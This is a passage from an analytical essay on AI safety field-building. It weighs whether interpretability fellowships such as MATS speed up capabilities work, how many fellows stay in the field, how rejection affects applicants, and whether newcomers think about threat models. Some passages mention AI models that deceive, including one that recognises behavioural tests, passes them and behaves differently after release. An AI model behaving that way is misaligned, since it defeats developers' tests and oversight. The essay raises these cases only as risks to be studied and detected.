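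A better test is to compare the good done by one more safety researcher with the harm done by one more capabilities researcher. In 2023 MATS put the break-even point at 5 to 10 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, reasoning that safety had more easy problems left to solve and that most capabilities researchers did work of little consequence, such as image generation. In his 2026 comment, Kidd raised the figure to about 100, though he also thought 10 was reasonable. By any of these estimates, a programme with eight people in safety for each one in capabilities does far more good than harm.

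The estimates assume that the people in safety jobs really do make AI safer. Suppose that a share f of them instead speed up capabilities as much as an ordinary capabilities researcher does, with no benefit to safety. If one real safety researcher offsets w capabilities researchers, the programme breaks even when

8(1 − f)w = 8f + 1.

If one safety researcher offsets five capabilities researchers (w = 5), the share who move to capabilities work (f) would have to reach 81% before the programme did net harm. That limit rises to 99% if w is 100 and falls to 44% if w is 1. One person in nine takes a capabilities job, which is well below all three limits, so the dispute is mostly about what the other eight contribute.

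A critic in the same discussion argued against those eight. Much alignment research makes current models reliable enough to use but may not work on systems far more capable than people. If companies always deploy models slightly beyond what their safety methods can handle, each improvement in reliability leads them to deploy a more powerful model that those methods still can't handle. The critic no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument, but thought such work might do more harm than good.

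Kidd accepts part of the premise. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work" and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also made language models follow instructions, which made them useful and attracted money and people to the whole industry. Kidd was undecided on whether the method had done more harm than good, and suspected that someone else would soon have developed it anyway.

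His example also shows a weakness in the break-even figures, which compare typical researchers. Someone who helps invent the next such method could speed up the field more than hundreds of others. A MATS fellow who joins Anthropic's pretraining team is also not the typical capabilities researcher MATS had in mind in 2023.

Headcounts also don't show which research has to be done in sequence. Some opponents of capabilities spillovers have used a toy model in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Any number of people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four parts that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years means alignment won't be finished in time, even if extra researchers complete all of the other 900. Studying the internals of models is probably among the work that many people can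 share, so more interpretability researchers would not shorten the 25 years.

Two years is a lot to attribute to 45 people, though. Adding them to the commenter's 10,000 capabilities researchers would increase the total by 0.45%. If progress were proportional to headcount, that would bring forward a date ten years away by about 16 days. The toy model is a good argument against a breakthrough in capabilities, but it gives much less reason to worry about a few dozen ordinary hires.

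A broader objection starts before MATS, with the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern about existential risk helped bring about. One commenter thought that if those companies count as results of recruiting people to the cause, the recruiting has probably done great net harm so far. The reply was that recruiting must then also get credit for the whole movement to reduce the risks, without which the world might face powerful AI a little later but with less understanding of it. Both sides are guessing about a world without AI safety recruiting. The Coefficient Giving essay concedes that such work can do harm but judges its overall effect positive.

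### Would they have worked on AI anyway?

If a fellow who takes a capabilities job would have taken a similar one without the fellowship, the fellowship has not sped up capabilities work. MATS made this argument in 2023, and believed that most of its fellows would have ended up working on AI regardless. Its median fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship and asked applicants hard questions about AI safety, partly to deter people who only wanted a way into the industry.

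Some of those conditions have weakened. In the January 2026 interview, Kidd said 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree. MATS had also begun to advertise more widely, including by sponsoring NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference where many attendees have no particular interest in safety.

The argument also applies less well to interpretability than to some other agendas, because interpretability attracts mathematicians and physicists with other career options. Nanda recalls in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. The organiser of the 2023 ARENA course also chose interpretability over finance. Neither went into capabilities work. But if someone with the same background later joined a pretraining team, interpretability would have brought the industry a capabilities researcher it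 might otherwise never have had.

### What capabilities teams could want from interpretability researchers

Some people in AI safety believe that interpretability attracts newcomers partly because it prepares them for well-paid machine learning jobs. Someone who has spent a year running experiments on language models can apply to a product team if no safety team makes an offer. They would have much less to show that team after a year working on the theory of agents. One proponent of this view suspects that companies like to support interpretability fellowships because they know how to judge the work and expect some fellows to move to capabilities later.

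That last step is doubtful. Another safety researcher found it plausible that newcomers choose interpretability for their own careers, but did not believe that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers, or lets Nanda teach fellows, to staff its capabilities teams. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already like machine learning engineering may choose the safety agenda that involves the most of it.

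The skills overlap most for engineers. Anthropic's interpretability team needed people who could shuffle 100 terabytes of data across many machines, and a pretraining team has similar problems. Knowing which attention heads in GPT-2 small copy a name is much less useful for pretraining. But the engineers Anthropic wants already have five to ten years of experience, so they could have joined a pretraining team without working on interpretability first.

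Pay probably does little to draw people at frontier laboratories into capabilities work, since Kidd said in the same interview that these companies pay safety staff at the same rates as everyone else. A researcher at a non-profit has more to gain financially from moving, but could get much the same pay rise by joining a safety team at a large company. The number of vacancies may matter more, since a fellow rejected by two small interpretability teams can still apply to many product teams.

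Interpretability researchers also have less reason to work at such a company than people pursuing some other agendas. Kidd pointed out that researchers at MATS, EleutherAI and FAR AI do excellent interpretability work on freely available models a step behind the best ones. He thought there was a stronger case that research on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one needs new and more capable models.

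There are few first-person accounts of moving from interpretability to capabilities work. The closest are the two short survey answers about pretraining at Anthropic, and neither includes what the person studied at MATS.

None of the ten people traced from Nanda's stream works on capabilities, but that is weak evidence of a low rate. If 10% of the stream had moved to capabilities work, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The sample also wasn't random, because most of the ten appear in a list of successful safety careers.

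### Do the findings speed up capabilities even if the researchers stay?

An interpretability researcher who never changes jobs could still help capabilities researchers by publishing. If someone discovers how a network stores facts, a competitor might use that to store them more efficiently. Keeping the results secret would prevent this, but it would also withhold them from developers who need them to make their models safer.

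People who make this argument have cited Hyena and steering vectors. Hyena replaces ordinary attention, which compares each word with every other and so needs roughly four times the computation when a text doubles in length. Hyena's computation grows more slowly. Steering vectors are vectors that researchers add to a model's activations or subtract from them.

A sceptic replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. The sceptic argued that a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique works well, and that steering with sparse autoencoders was not obviously better than other ways of steering. The sceptic had not looked closely at Hyena, but expected most replacements for attention that use less compute to disappoint.

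The contribution to capabilities that is hardest to rule out is interpretability's general influence on how researchers think. Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, has shaped how many researchers picture a neural network, and a clearer picture may have led some of them to better designs. One participant compared his influence to that of a good linear algebra textbook, which has surely helped machine learning even though nobody can identify a specific model it improved. The sceptic replied that the intuitions most useful for capabilities seemed to come from elsewhere, but both claims are hard to test.

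Published work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the sceptic. Nanda's team found sparse autoencoders disappointing as classifiers, and no current technique for explaining a network passes Leo Gao's strictest test. Methods this limited are unlikely to have transformed the training of large models. Goodfire's investors evidently expect its tools to be worth a lot of money, but their investment doesn't show that the tools work.

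There are two reasons for caution. Companies do not publish everything they do in training, so an outsider could easily miss a contribution. The sceptic also expected interpretability to start helping capabilities as it improved, but was unsure whether it would help more or less than working on capabilities directly.

If interpretability speeds up AI development in the next few years, the most likely way may be the one Kidd described for human feedback. Interpretability already plays a part in Anthropic's safety audits, and Nanda wants to use probes as monitors. Researchers who build good audits and monitors would be doing the safety work they set out to do, but a company that has these tools can release a more capable model with more confidence, and perhaps sooner.

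## Who left, or never found a post?

Few people who have written about their careers left AI safety altogether after holding an interpretability job. There is more evidence of people who trained for a safety post and struggled to find one. Many more applied for a fellowship and never got in, and nobody appears to have published a follow-up on what they did next.

People who left a post should be counted separately from people who never found one. A fellow who finished an interpretability project, applied for safety jobs and gave up has left the field, as has someone who quit an interpretability team, but the fellow never had a post to leave. Applicants who never got into a fellowship may not have done a substantial safety project, so they may not count as interpretability entrants. Alumni surveys miss these applicants because they cover only people who were admitted.

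Even among alumni, it is hard to tell who looked for a post and failed. In MATS's 2024 survey, 54% of respondents (about 39 people) had applied for a job since their fellowship and got past the first round. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If all 39 gave details, about 25 had accepted a job and 14 had not. The other 33 respondents had either not applied or not got past the first round. MATS reports them as one group, so a doctoral student who wasn't looking for a job is counted with someone who was rejected dozens of times.

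### Independent research on short grants

Many people work as independent researchers between a fellowship and a job, as 29% of the survey's respondents did. They typically have no employer or manager and live on a grant that lasts some months, and they have to look for the next grant while doing the research the current one funds.

MATS built its extension for the winter 2023-24 cohort around such grants. Forty-two fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, and 30 received money. Another five already had grants they could use. The extension ran from April to mid-July, so anyone who wanted to continue after that needed another source of income.

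One respondent to the 2024 survey had spent years applying for any AI safety position that fitted their constraints. They had tried short grants, found them too stressful, and begun to doubt that they would achieve much that someone else wouldn't. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" while explaining how much the people they had met through MATS had helped.

Others seemed happier working independently. One respondent had about ten independent project ideas and planned to start with quick ones that built on other people's work, so that the results would not be forgotten after a few upvotes on LessWrong. Another was doing an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp and had just finished a separate introductory fellowship. The 29% figure doesn't distinguish between people who choose independent research and those who do it because they have no job.

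MATS now offers longer support after the first three months, through a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS says about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and it accepts roughly 80% of those who apply. If both figures describe the same cohorts, about 94% of fellows apply. The extension should relieve much of the stress and isolation that alumni described in 2024, but it also means fellows find out later whether an employer wants them.

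### What fellows thought stood in their way

At the end of the winter 2023-24 programme, MATS asked its fellows what obstacles they faced to a successful career in AI safety research. The most common answer, given by over 60%, was their publication record. Fewer gave that answer than at the start of the programme, and MATS thought fellows had concentrated more on publishable projects than the previous cohort had.

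Funding came second and had become a bigger obstacle during the programme. MATS suggested that fellows worried less about money at the start because they had just received a grant to attend, and noted that fewer mentors had hired their fellows straight after the programme than in the previous summer. Fellows' ability to write grant proposals was not the main difficulty. At the start, 69% felt unconfident about submitting one, but by the end 82% felt confident.

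The mentors judged that 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, but that only 23 (41%) could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company in that time. Employers of interpretability researchers want a research record, but the mentors' estimates suggest that many fellows could build one and still not get such an offer. The question about offers didn't cover non-profits or government, so more than 41% could have had some route into a safety post.

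Some of the other obstacles were ordinary and not specific to interpretability. One fellow worried about getting past the initial CV screening. Another needed money for a doctorate and had not spent the three months they thought it would take to prepare for coding interviews. About half of the cohort's presentations featured interpretability, so many of these worries probably came from people who entered through it.

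### The applicants MATS turned away

Segerie argued in 2023 that interpretability's popularity had also made the interpretability streams at MATS so competitive that they rejected many people, some of whom then lost their motivation to work on AI safety. The numbers partly support his point about competition, but there is very little evidence about motivation.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022, 15% in the winter of 2023-24 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. In the winter of 2023-24, individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants, but MATS did not say which mentors worked on interpretability. Nanda took 30 people into his online training phase that winter, and only 10 went on to the research phase. A commenter on an earlier round had complained that people might have kept their whole summer free for MATS, only to learn late that they would not continue.

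Summer 2026 was the first round with a published comparison between subjects. For each subject, MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* counts the people who reached the last stage of selection and applied to at least one stream in that subject. It then counts how many of them made the ranked candidate list of at least one of those streams.

| Subject | Streams | Applicants at the last stage | Ranked | Share ranked |
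|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 | 9.4% |

Interpretability was the hardest of the three to get into, though not by much. The gap of 2.6 percentage points between interpretability and control could be chance, since its margin of error is about ±3 points. The table leaves out Nanda's stream, for which there seems to be no published count of applicants. A place on a ranked list was not an offer either. Across all subjects, 126 of the 189 ranked applicants received one, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

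Most of these applicants were also open to work outside interpretability. Only 804 people reached the last stage in total, so at least 499 of the 604 who applied to an interpretability stream (83%) must also have applied to an evaluations stream. Applicants who were rejected from the interpretability streams in 2026 usually had another chance in the same round.

It is harder to find out how rejection affected people's motivation. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, written by someone who has received several rejections, warns that rejections can discourage people enough to drop out of AI safety. It criticises many programmes for sending the same letter to every rejected applicant, including those who nearly got in. This account is plausible, but it doesn't show how many people leave this way.

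In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda wrote that some unsuccessful applicants had told him they enjoyed the application so much that they decided to pursue a research career. One person he didn't select after his winter 2022-23 training phase said the training had helped them decide whether they wanted to do mechanistic interpretability in the long term. People who were discouraged are less likely to write to him about it.

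Some rejected applicants apply again. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 (569 people) had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* These returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. MATS has also encouraged people who do not get past Nanda's training phase to reapply, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* promised them $4,800 for their time. But the number who returned doesn't show what share gave up, because it leaves out everyone who stopped applying.

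A rejection is also a rather unreliable judgement of someone's ability. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that in summer 2026, Nanda's separate selection process advanced 23 applicants, 14 of whom had failed MATS's general screen. At least one stream later ranked eight of those 14. *MATS fellow selection* found that, in three earlier cohorts, application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, so applications may predict more across all applicants. Even so, someone who leaves AI safety because one programme rejected them may be drawing too strong a conclusion.

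The best group to follow up would be the 63 people whom a stream ranked in 2026 but who got no offer. They came close to getting in, so MATS could compare their careers after two years with those of the 126 people who got offers. If about half of each group were working in safety, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±15 percentage points. The comparison would be too imprecise to detect a small effect, but it would show whether missing a place often ended a career in the field.

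### How 80% can stay when most people never enter

A retention rate reveals little about everyone the field attracted, because it leaves out applicants who were turned down. For summer 2026, MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers. If all 126 people accepted and 80% of them, about 101, were working in AI safety two years later, MATS could truthfully report a retention rate of 80%.

What happened to the other 2,077 applicants has no effect on that figure. Let r be the share of them who enter AI safety some other way. The share of all applicants working in the field is then

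(101 + 2,077r) / 2,203.

If none of the applicants MATS turned away find another way into AI safety, 4.6% of all applicants end up in the field. If one in ten of those turned away does, the share is 14%. For even half of all applicants to end up in AI safety, 48% of those turned away would have to enter without MATS.

The true value of r is unknown but surely above zero, since people can join another fellowship, start a doctorate or apply directly for a job, and some applicants may already work in safety. The 2,203 also include people who wanted to study policy or other subjects, so the result is not an estimate for interpretability. But the calculation leaves out everyone who was interested and never applied. One person new to AI, with no technical background, wrote that the mentors' narrow projects had made them unsure about applying.

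### Where leavers went, and why

Only a few of the people who left have said what they did next. One respondent to the 2024 survey had become a postdoctoral researcher on subjects other than alignment and thought about alignment in their spare time. Others mentioned plans that would keep them in AI safety. One wanted to continue working on AI policy in the US government, and another was considering a move into governance because that field seemed to lack technical knowledge. A third respondent would decide after their current project whether to leave technical research for something like grantmaking or helping to run a fellowship.

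None of the published answers describes a move into teaching or ordinary software work. Software is an obvious fallback, though, since 21% of the winter 2023-24 fellows said they would probably have spent that winter at a technology company outside alignment if MATS hadn't existed. MATS expects some alumni to return to academia or build skills in industry before coming back to safety. A survey taken before they came back would count them as having left.

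People mostly cite money, jobs and belonging. The respondent who had applied for years mentioned the stress of short grants and a lack of suitable positions. Another found MATS slightly negative overall because it made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community. Their interest declined afterwards, though they didn't blame only MATS and wondered whether the realisation might be for the better.

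None of these people blamed interpretability. The closest case is Daniel Tan, who lost his enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability but became interested in other safety questions. MATS also found that an interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among survey respondents who planned to continue in research, which would be surprising if the subject were driving people out. This evidence is weak because the survey was voluntary, and according to *MATS fellow selection*, a later voluntary survey of MATS alumni leaned towards those who were engaged and successful.

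People could still leave partly because they chose interpretability, even if no one gives that as the reason. A fellow who found no opening on an interpretability team would probably blame the job market, even if a paper on evaluations might have led to an offer from another team.

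## Do people drawn by the puzzle engage with threat models?

People who enter through interpretability and reach a selective fellowship can probably explain which danger their work addresses, since at least one large programme has made its fellows write this down. It is much less certain that they chose the work because of that danger. Most of the direct evidence comes from a single MATS cohort, and we can learn little from it about newcomers who never reached such a fellowship.

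### The honeypot

It is unclear who first complained that interpretability attracts people who like puzzles but don't think much about risk. An early version appears in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, where Segerie called the subject a "honeypot" for junior researchers. He thought it recruited technical people very well, but that most of them would then do more good in another part of AI safety unless they had an unusual talent for interpretability. His complaint was about where recruits end up. He came closest to accusing anyone of ignoring threat models when he remarked that he had asked few questions when he started out himself.

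*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 essay, urges people who want to prevent an AI disaster to start from how their actions could prevent it, and not to take a job just because it has "safety" in the title. One commenter, who had spoken to a fair number of people joining the field, thought interpretability was more accessible to academics and to "the kind of person who hasn't spent a lot of time thinking about alignment". Another wondered how seriously people were thinking about how the work would have an impact. In a separate discussion, a participant wrote that many people in more conventional safety research, including interpretability, hadn't understood the alignment problem well enough to see what their work might be missing.

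The full claim is that interpretability attracts people because it is interesting, that this interest replaces reasoning about risk, and that they therefore choose unimportant problems or gradually leave AI safety. Any one part can be true without the others. For example, a mathematician might take up interpretability because she enjoys it, read about deceptive models in her first month, and choose a sensible project as a result.

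### Why people choose it

Newcomers liked interpretability in 2023, but its well-defined projects and quick feedback can also attract people who are worried about AI. Most other research that might help with AI systems far more capable than people has neither, and a researcher who commented on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* called that work "utterly soul grinding". Someone very worried about AI could spend six months on it, get nowhere, and move to interpretability to achieve something.

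Richard Ngo suggested a similar reason in his reply to Segerie. He thought so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw no equally promising alternative, and that the best remedy was for someone to make a convincing case for the alternatives. If he is right, many of these people did reason about risk, though they may have considered few options.

Hiring may also explain why critics see interpretability researchers as ignoring the larger questions. Safety teams at large companies do a lot of engineering, so they favour people who can make immediate progress on a problem someone else has defined. Those people have had less need to think about which problems matter. A critic who mostly meets employed researchers could then conclude that interpretability attracts such people, when the cause is that employers selected for other strengths.

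Researchers who love the subject can also have a theory of impact. Chris Olah's note *Interpretability Dreams* ends with a section on beauty and curiosity, which Segerie compares to a hymn, but it also has a section on how mechanistic interpretability fits into safety. Olah hopes to solve superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so that researchers can check the whole network for dangerous behaviour. Segerie thinks this plan will fail, partly because a concept isn't dangerous in itself. A model that represents guns may only be good at recognising them. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that Olah had no plan.

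Olah is hardly a typical recruit, so Segerie's account of himself is better evidence about newcomers. He describes the attraction as partly an illusion. After five hours on induction heads and related mechanisms, he felt that he understood far more than he did. He also recalls giving a talk on AI risks that was followed by a presentation on interpretability. Afterward, a newcomer in the audience asked what the point of interpretability was, a question Segerie had once skipped.

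### What MATS fellows wrote

About half of the closing presentations in MATS's winter 2023-24 program featured interpretability. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that every fellow had to submit a research plan halfway through the ten-week research phase. The plan had to name the threat model or risk factor behind the research, give a theory of change (MATS's term for a theory of impact), and describe a project that would put that theory into practice. Ten MATS alumni marked the plans.

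| Part of the plan | Marks available | Median mark | Median as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model or risk factor | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Theory of change | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Whole plan | 100 | 76 | 76% |

The three medians add up to 79 rather than 76, which is possible because the fellow with the median score on one part may not have the median score on another. Fellows did slightly worse on threat models than on the rest, but 15 out of 20 doesn't suggest that they ignored the subject.

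For example, a hypothetical fellow who studies how a model recognises tests might write only that AI could become deceptive, which is too vague to show what would prevent it. A better answer would explain that a developer relies on behavioural tests before release, and that a model which recognises the tests could pass them and behave differently afterwards. It would add that a tool for detecting this recognition would show the developer when to distrust a good result.

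These medians describe the whole cohort, so they give little indication of how the interpretability fellows did. If all 63 fellows submitted a plan, at least 32 of them scored 15 or more on the threat model. If about 33 fellows worked on interpretability, the number of them who reached 15 could be anywhere from two, if all 30 other fellows did, to all 33. Neither extreme is likely, but MATS would have to separate the marks by subject to show whether the two groups scored differently.

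Fellows submitted their plans about five weeks into their research, and many had applied with a particular mentor's subject in mind. So a fellow could have chosen a project because it looked fun and found a threat model for it later. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* warns against this habit. It advises researchers to ask who will cite their work, because almost anyone can think of a story in which the work does some good.

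MATS also helped fellows with their plans, through a workshop and office hours on the assignment and a separate workshop on theories of change. Fellows had an incentive to make the plans convincing, because MATS sometimes used the marks to decide who could stay for the extension, and many fellows reused parts of their plans in grant applications. The marks are therefore decent evidence that most fellows could connect their research to a risk when they had help and an incentive, but weak evidence of what they thought about otherwise.

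Fellows also rated themselves on four measures at the start and end of the programme. For theory of change, 5 out of 10 meant a rough idea of the risks but a weaker grasp of which research would help most, and 10 meant that a well-developed account of the risks guided the fellow's own research direction. The average rating for theory of change rose by 1.25 points, less than for breadth of knowledge (1.93), technical depth (1.53) or the ability to choose and adjust a line of research, called research taste (1.35). The programme seems to have taught fellows more about the field than about why their own work mattered, although the differences are small and people may use such scales inconsistently.

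Mentors gave fellows an average of 7.0 for theory of change, compared with 7.4 for technical depth, 7.2 for taste and 6.9 for breadth. If the typical fellow had been technically gifted but uninterested in the purpose of the research, the gap between depth and theory of change should have been much wider. But mentors are likely to find the theory of impact for their chosen subject persuasive, and may give credit to fellows who repeat it well.

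Attendance at the programme's discussions of AI strategy is harder to interpret. MATS held seven, on questions such as how hard alignment is and which safety research to prioritise, and expected fellows to come unless they opted out. The median fellow attended four, and over half would have preferred fewer. Fellows may have skipped sessions because they didn't care about these questions, but also because they were busy or already knew the material. One fellow complained that each session took about half a day including the reading, which became difficult as deadlines approached, and another found the discussions too basic for anyone who already read LessWrong.

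People in Nanda's stream had more specific preparation. His month of online training included technical reading and discussion groups on topics like whether mechanistic interpretability is useful. Nanda had also written a list of 20 theories of impact for interpretability, which Segerie used as the starting point for his criticism. Newcomers who learned interpretability from Nanda would have had trouble avoiding the question of whether it was useful.

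### Before and after selection

MATS told prospective applicants that its ideal candidate wanted a career in AI safety in order to reduce catastrophic risk, and already knew about as much as someone who had finished an introductory alignment course. In a survey by Rocket and colleagues, 24% of fellows said they would otherwise have spent that winter doing independent alignment research without a mentor. These fellows were committed before they arrived, whereas the students at Segerie's bootcamps, many of whom were new to the subject, may have thought much less about risk.

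The ARENA organiser reported that participants, who were newer to the field, became more positive about technical safety research as a whole. That doesn't show how well they understood the risks, because someone can become more enthusiastic about the research after several enjoyable weeks without being able to describe one way an AI system could cause a disaster.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When he asked which research would most reduce existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future), mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer, with six people in favour and two against. All 17 accepted to some extent that AI could pose such a risk, so the experts who favoured interpretability did have a view about the danger.

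Evan Hubinger told McLean that deception was the main property to test AI systems for, and that only mechanistic interpretability could rule it out completely. Ajeya Cotra, another interviewee, also wanted to find dangerous behaviour but preferred behavioural tests. She thought they could provide perhaps 85% of what was needed, whereas interpretability might need breakthroughs that would come too late. But McLean chose his interviewees partly for their seniority, and anyone who had left the field for lack of interest in the risks would not have been available to interview.

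A better test would ask newcomers why they chose their subject before a programme teaches them how to answer. It could put the same questions to people starting in evaluations and control, who may also have chosen their subjects for the interesting problems. If 40% of interpretability newcomers and 40% of evaluations newcomers could not describe a threat model, that result would give no reason to single out interpretability.

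### Does starting from a threat model lead to better problems?

In his reply to Segerie, Ngo strongly disagreed that puzzle-minded researchers would choose better problems by working backwards from a disaster, as critics of their choices usually assume. He argued that nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for, a point he later made again with the example of Newton. He thought interpretability was worth pursuing simply because it was the best hope for a principled understanding of deep learning (the training of large neural networks). He also thought that people in alignment worked backwards from their goals too much, and that most machine learning researchers did so too little.

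Ngo also shows that a researcher can engage with threat models without planning research around them. When McLean asked him how better scientific institutions would reduce the risk from AI, Ngo answered that he could make something up but mostly tried not to. He has thought about AI risk for years and deliberately avoids planning his research that way. Judging researchers by whether they can explain how each project would avert a disaster would fail both Ngo and someone who had never heard of deceptive alignment.

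Segerie replied that Ngo's argument would justify almost any research. He thought the only way to tell whether a subject is promising is to examine its particular plans and difficulties. Another commenter agreed with Segerie, arguing that a real understanding of neural networks would be wonderful but that current interpretability research wasn't providing it in a form that would help safety soon. A third compared interpretability researchers to the watchmakers, gunsmiths and opticians who didn't care about astronomy but whose work eventually made space telescopes possible.

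The historical examples are persuasive about science as a whole, but less persuasive about how a newcomer should spend the next two years, because the watchmakers had centuries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which defends ambitious research against the pragmatic kind, concedes that it is hard to persuade people to bet on slow progress in understanding when they expect powerful AI soon. Ngo agreed that newcomers were probably putting too much weight on interpretability, given the share of junior projects that Segerie had reported. His argument therefore supports having some people follow their curiosity, but not sending most newcomers to the same subject.

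Also, more attention to threat models would probably not move people out of interpretability. Segerie cites Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only levels 7 and 8 would help against deception. The field had reached level 2 in 2023, and Segerie concluded that researchers should look for other ways to deal with deception. Hubinger replied that Segerie had left out the other half of his view, that methods without interpretability looked even harder. Both men had thought carefully about deception and accepted the same estimate of the field's progress, but they reached opposite conclusions about what to work on.

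A newcomer who considers a wider range of dangers might well choose a different subject. Segerie suggests counting how many of the risks listed by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, interpretability could solve. He thinks at least half don't directly involve deception or interpretability. Someone whose main worry is that a small group will use obedient AI to seize power has little reason to study attention heads. Newcomers who learn about only one threat model, from interpretability researchers, are likely to miss that other risks may call for different research.

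When Segerie later reviewed his own essay, he had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to a concept. He said some of his original claims were now incorrect, but he stood by what he had written about the community's priorities and still wanted everyone working on interpretability to engage with his arguments. The disappointing results Nanda's team had with sparse autoencoders count against one of his reasons for optimism. His review also shows that someone can become more optimistic that interpretability will work without changing their view on how many newcomers should do it.

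### Easy problems

*The Field of AI Alignment* accuses most of AI safety, not just interpretability, of choosing problems poorly. It compares researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. It argues that the field rewards people for solving easy problems, including ones that have little to do with whether humanity survives.

One illustration from the same debate describes how this could happen to someone who does care about the risks. Carol starts to think about a hard problem, sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns back to an easier one, almost by reflex. A reader asked whether this really happens, since people gain respect for pointing out new difficulties, and was told that it absolutely does. Because Carol's problem is frustration, teaching her about threat models might not help.

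Short fellowships encourage the same choice. MATS fellows had ten weeks of research before giving a presentation, and many also wanted a publication. A fellow who picked a hard problem and hadn't found an approach by the fifth week would have had very little to put in the research plan. One researcher wrote that they had recently stopped focusing on papers, were happier for it, and would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. Someone who read only this researcher's earlier papers could have mistaken funding pressure for a lack of interest in hard problems.

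There is also a case for starting with easy problems. A commenter sceptical of the streetlight argument expected the most useful research to come from people who try something simple, get a strange result and investigate it. If no one knows which hard problem matters most, studying many small ones quickly is a reasonable way to find out. The commenter's opponent replied that this works only if researchers are studying the right object, and doubted that today's language models were similar enough to the systems that might eventually be dangerous. They disagreed about the nature of AI, and people drawn by the puzzle could take either side, as could people worried about the danger.

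Before its winter 2023-24 career fair, MATS asked fellows which organisations they most wanted to meet, and the 23 who answered put Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI at the top. A commenter on the retrospective suspected that most fellows would do more good elsewhere, and asked whether the answers reflected something about how people at MATS thought. A reply offered the simpler explanation that many fellows worked on subjects, the largest being interpretability, whose leading teams were at those companies. If so, an early choice of subject, perhaps made out of interest, shaped where people wanted to work.

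### Does early engagement predict who stays?

If people who come for the puzzle drift away, those who thought hard about risk at the start should be more likely to remain in AI safety, though not necessarily in interpretability. Someone who took up interpretability to prevent deception has a reason to leave when another method looks better, while someone who simply enjoys reverse-engineering networks has a reason to stay. So if an unusually high share of a cohort still specializes in interpretability, that could mean its members cared less about the risks.

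The individual careers are consistent with this but don't establish it. Segerie began without asking many questions, but by 2023 he was arguing that AI safety should put more effort into governance and coordination. Daniel Tan lost interest in mechanistic interpretability partly because it seemed remote from the conceptual questions he cared about. A third person quit alignment research altogether, citing in part the behaviour of funders and programme organisers.

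MATS could test the idea with its existing research plans by comparing each fellow's threat-model mark with what that person was doing two years later. One cohort would reveal an effect of early engagement only if it were quite large, because chance could easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.25 among 63 fellows, or about 0.34 among the 33 or so who worked on interpretability.

Even a clear correlation would need careful interpretation. A good grade could help a fellow get into the extension, and the four extra months of support could keep them in the field regardless of how much they cared about threat models. MATS had also selected all the fellows partly for their concern about AI risk, so they would differ less from one another than newcomers generally do. Following all applicants, including those MATS rejected, would give a fairer test, provided MATS recorded their reasons for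 choosing a subject before deciding whom to admit.
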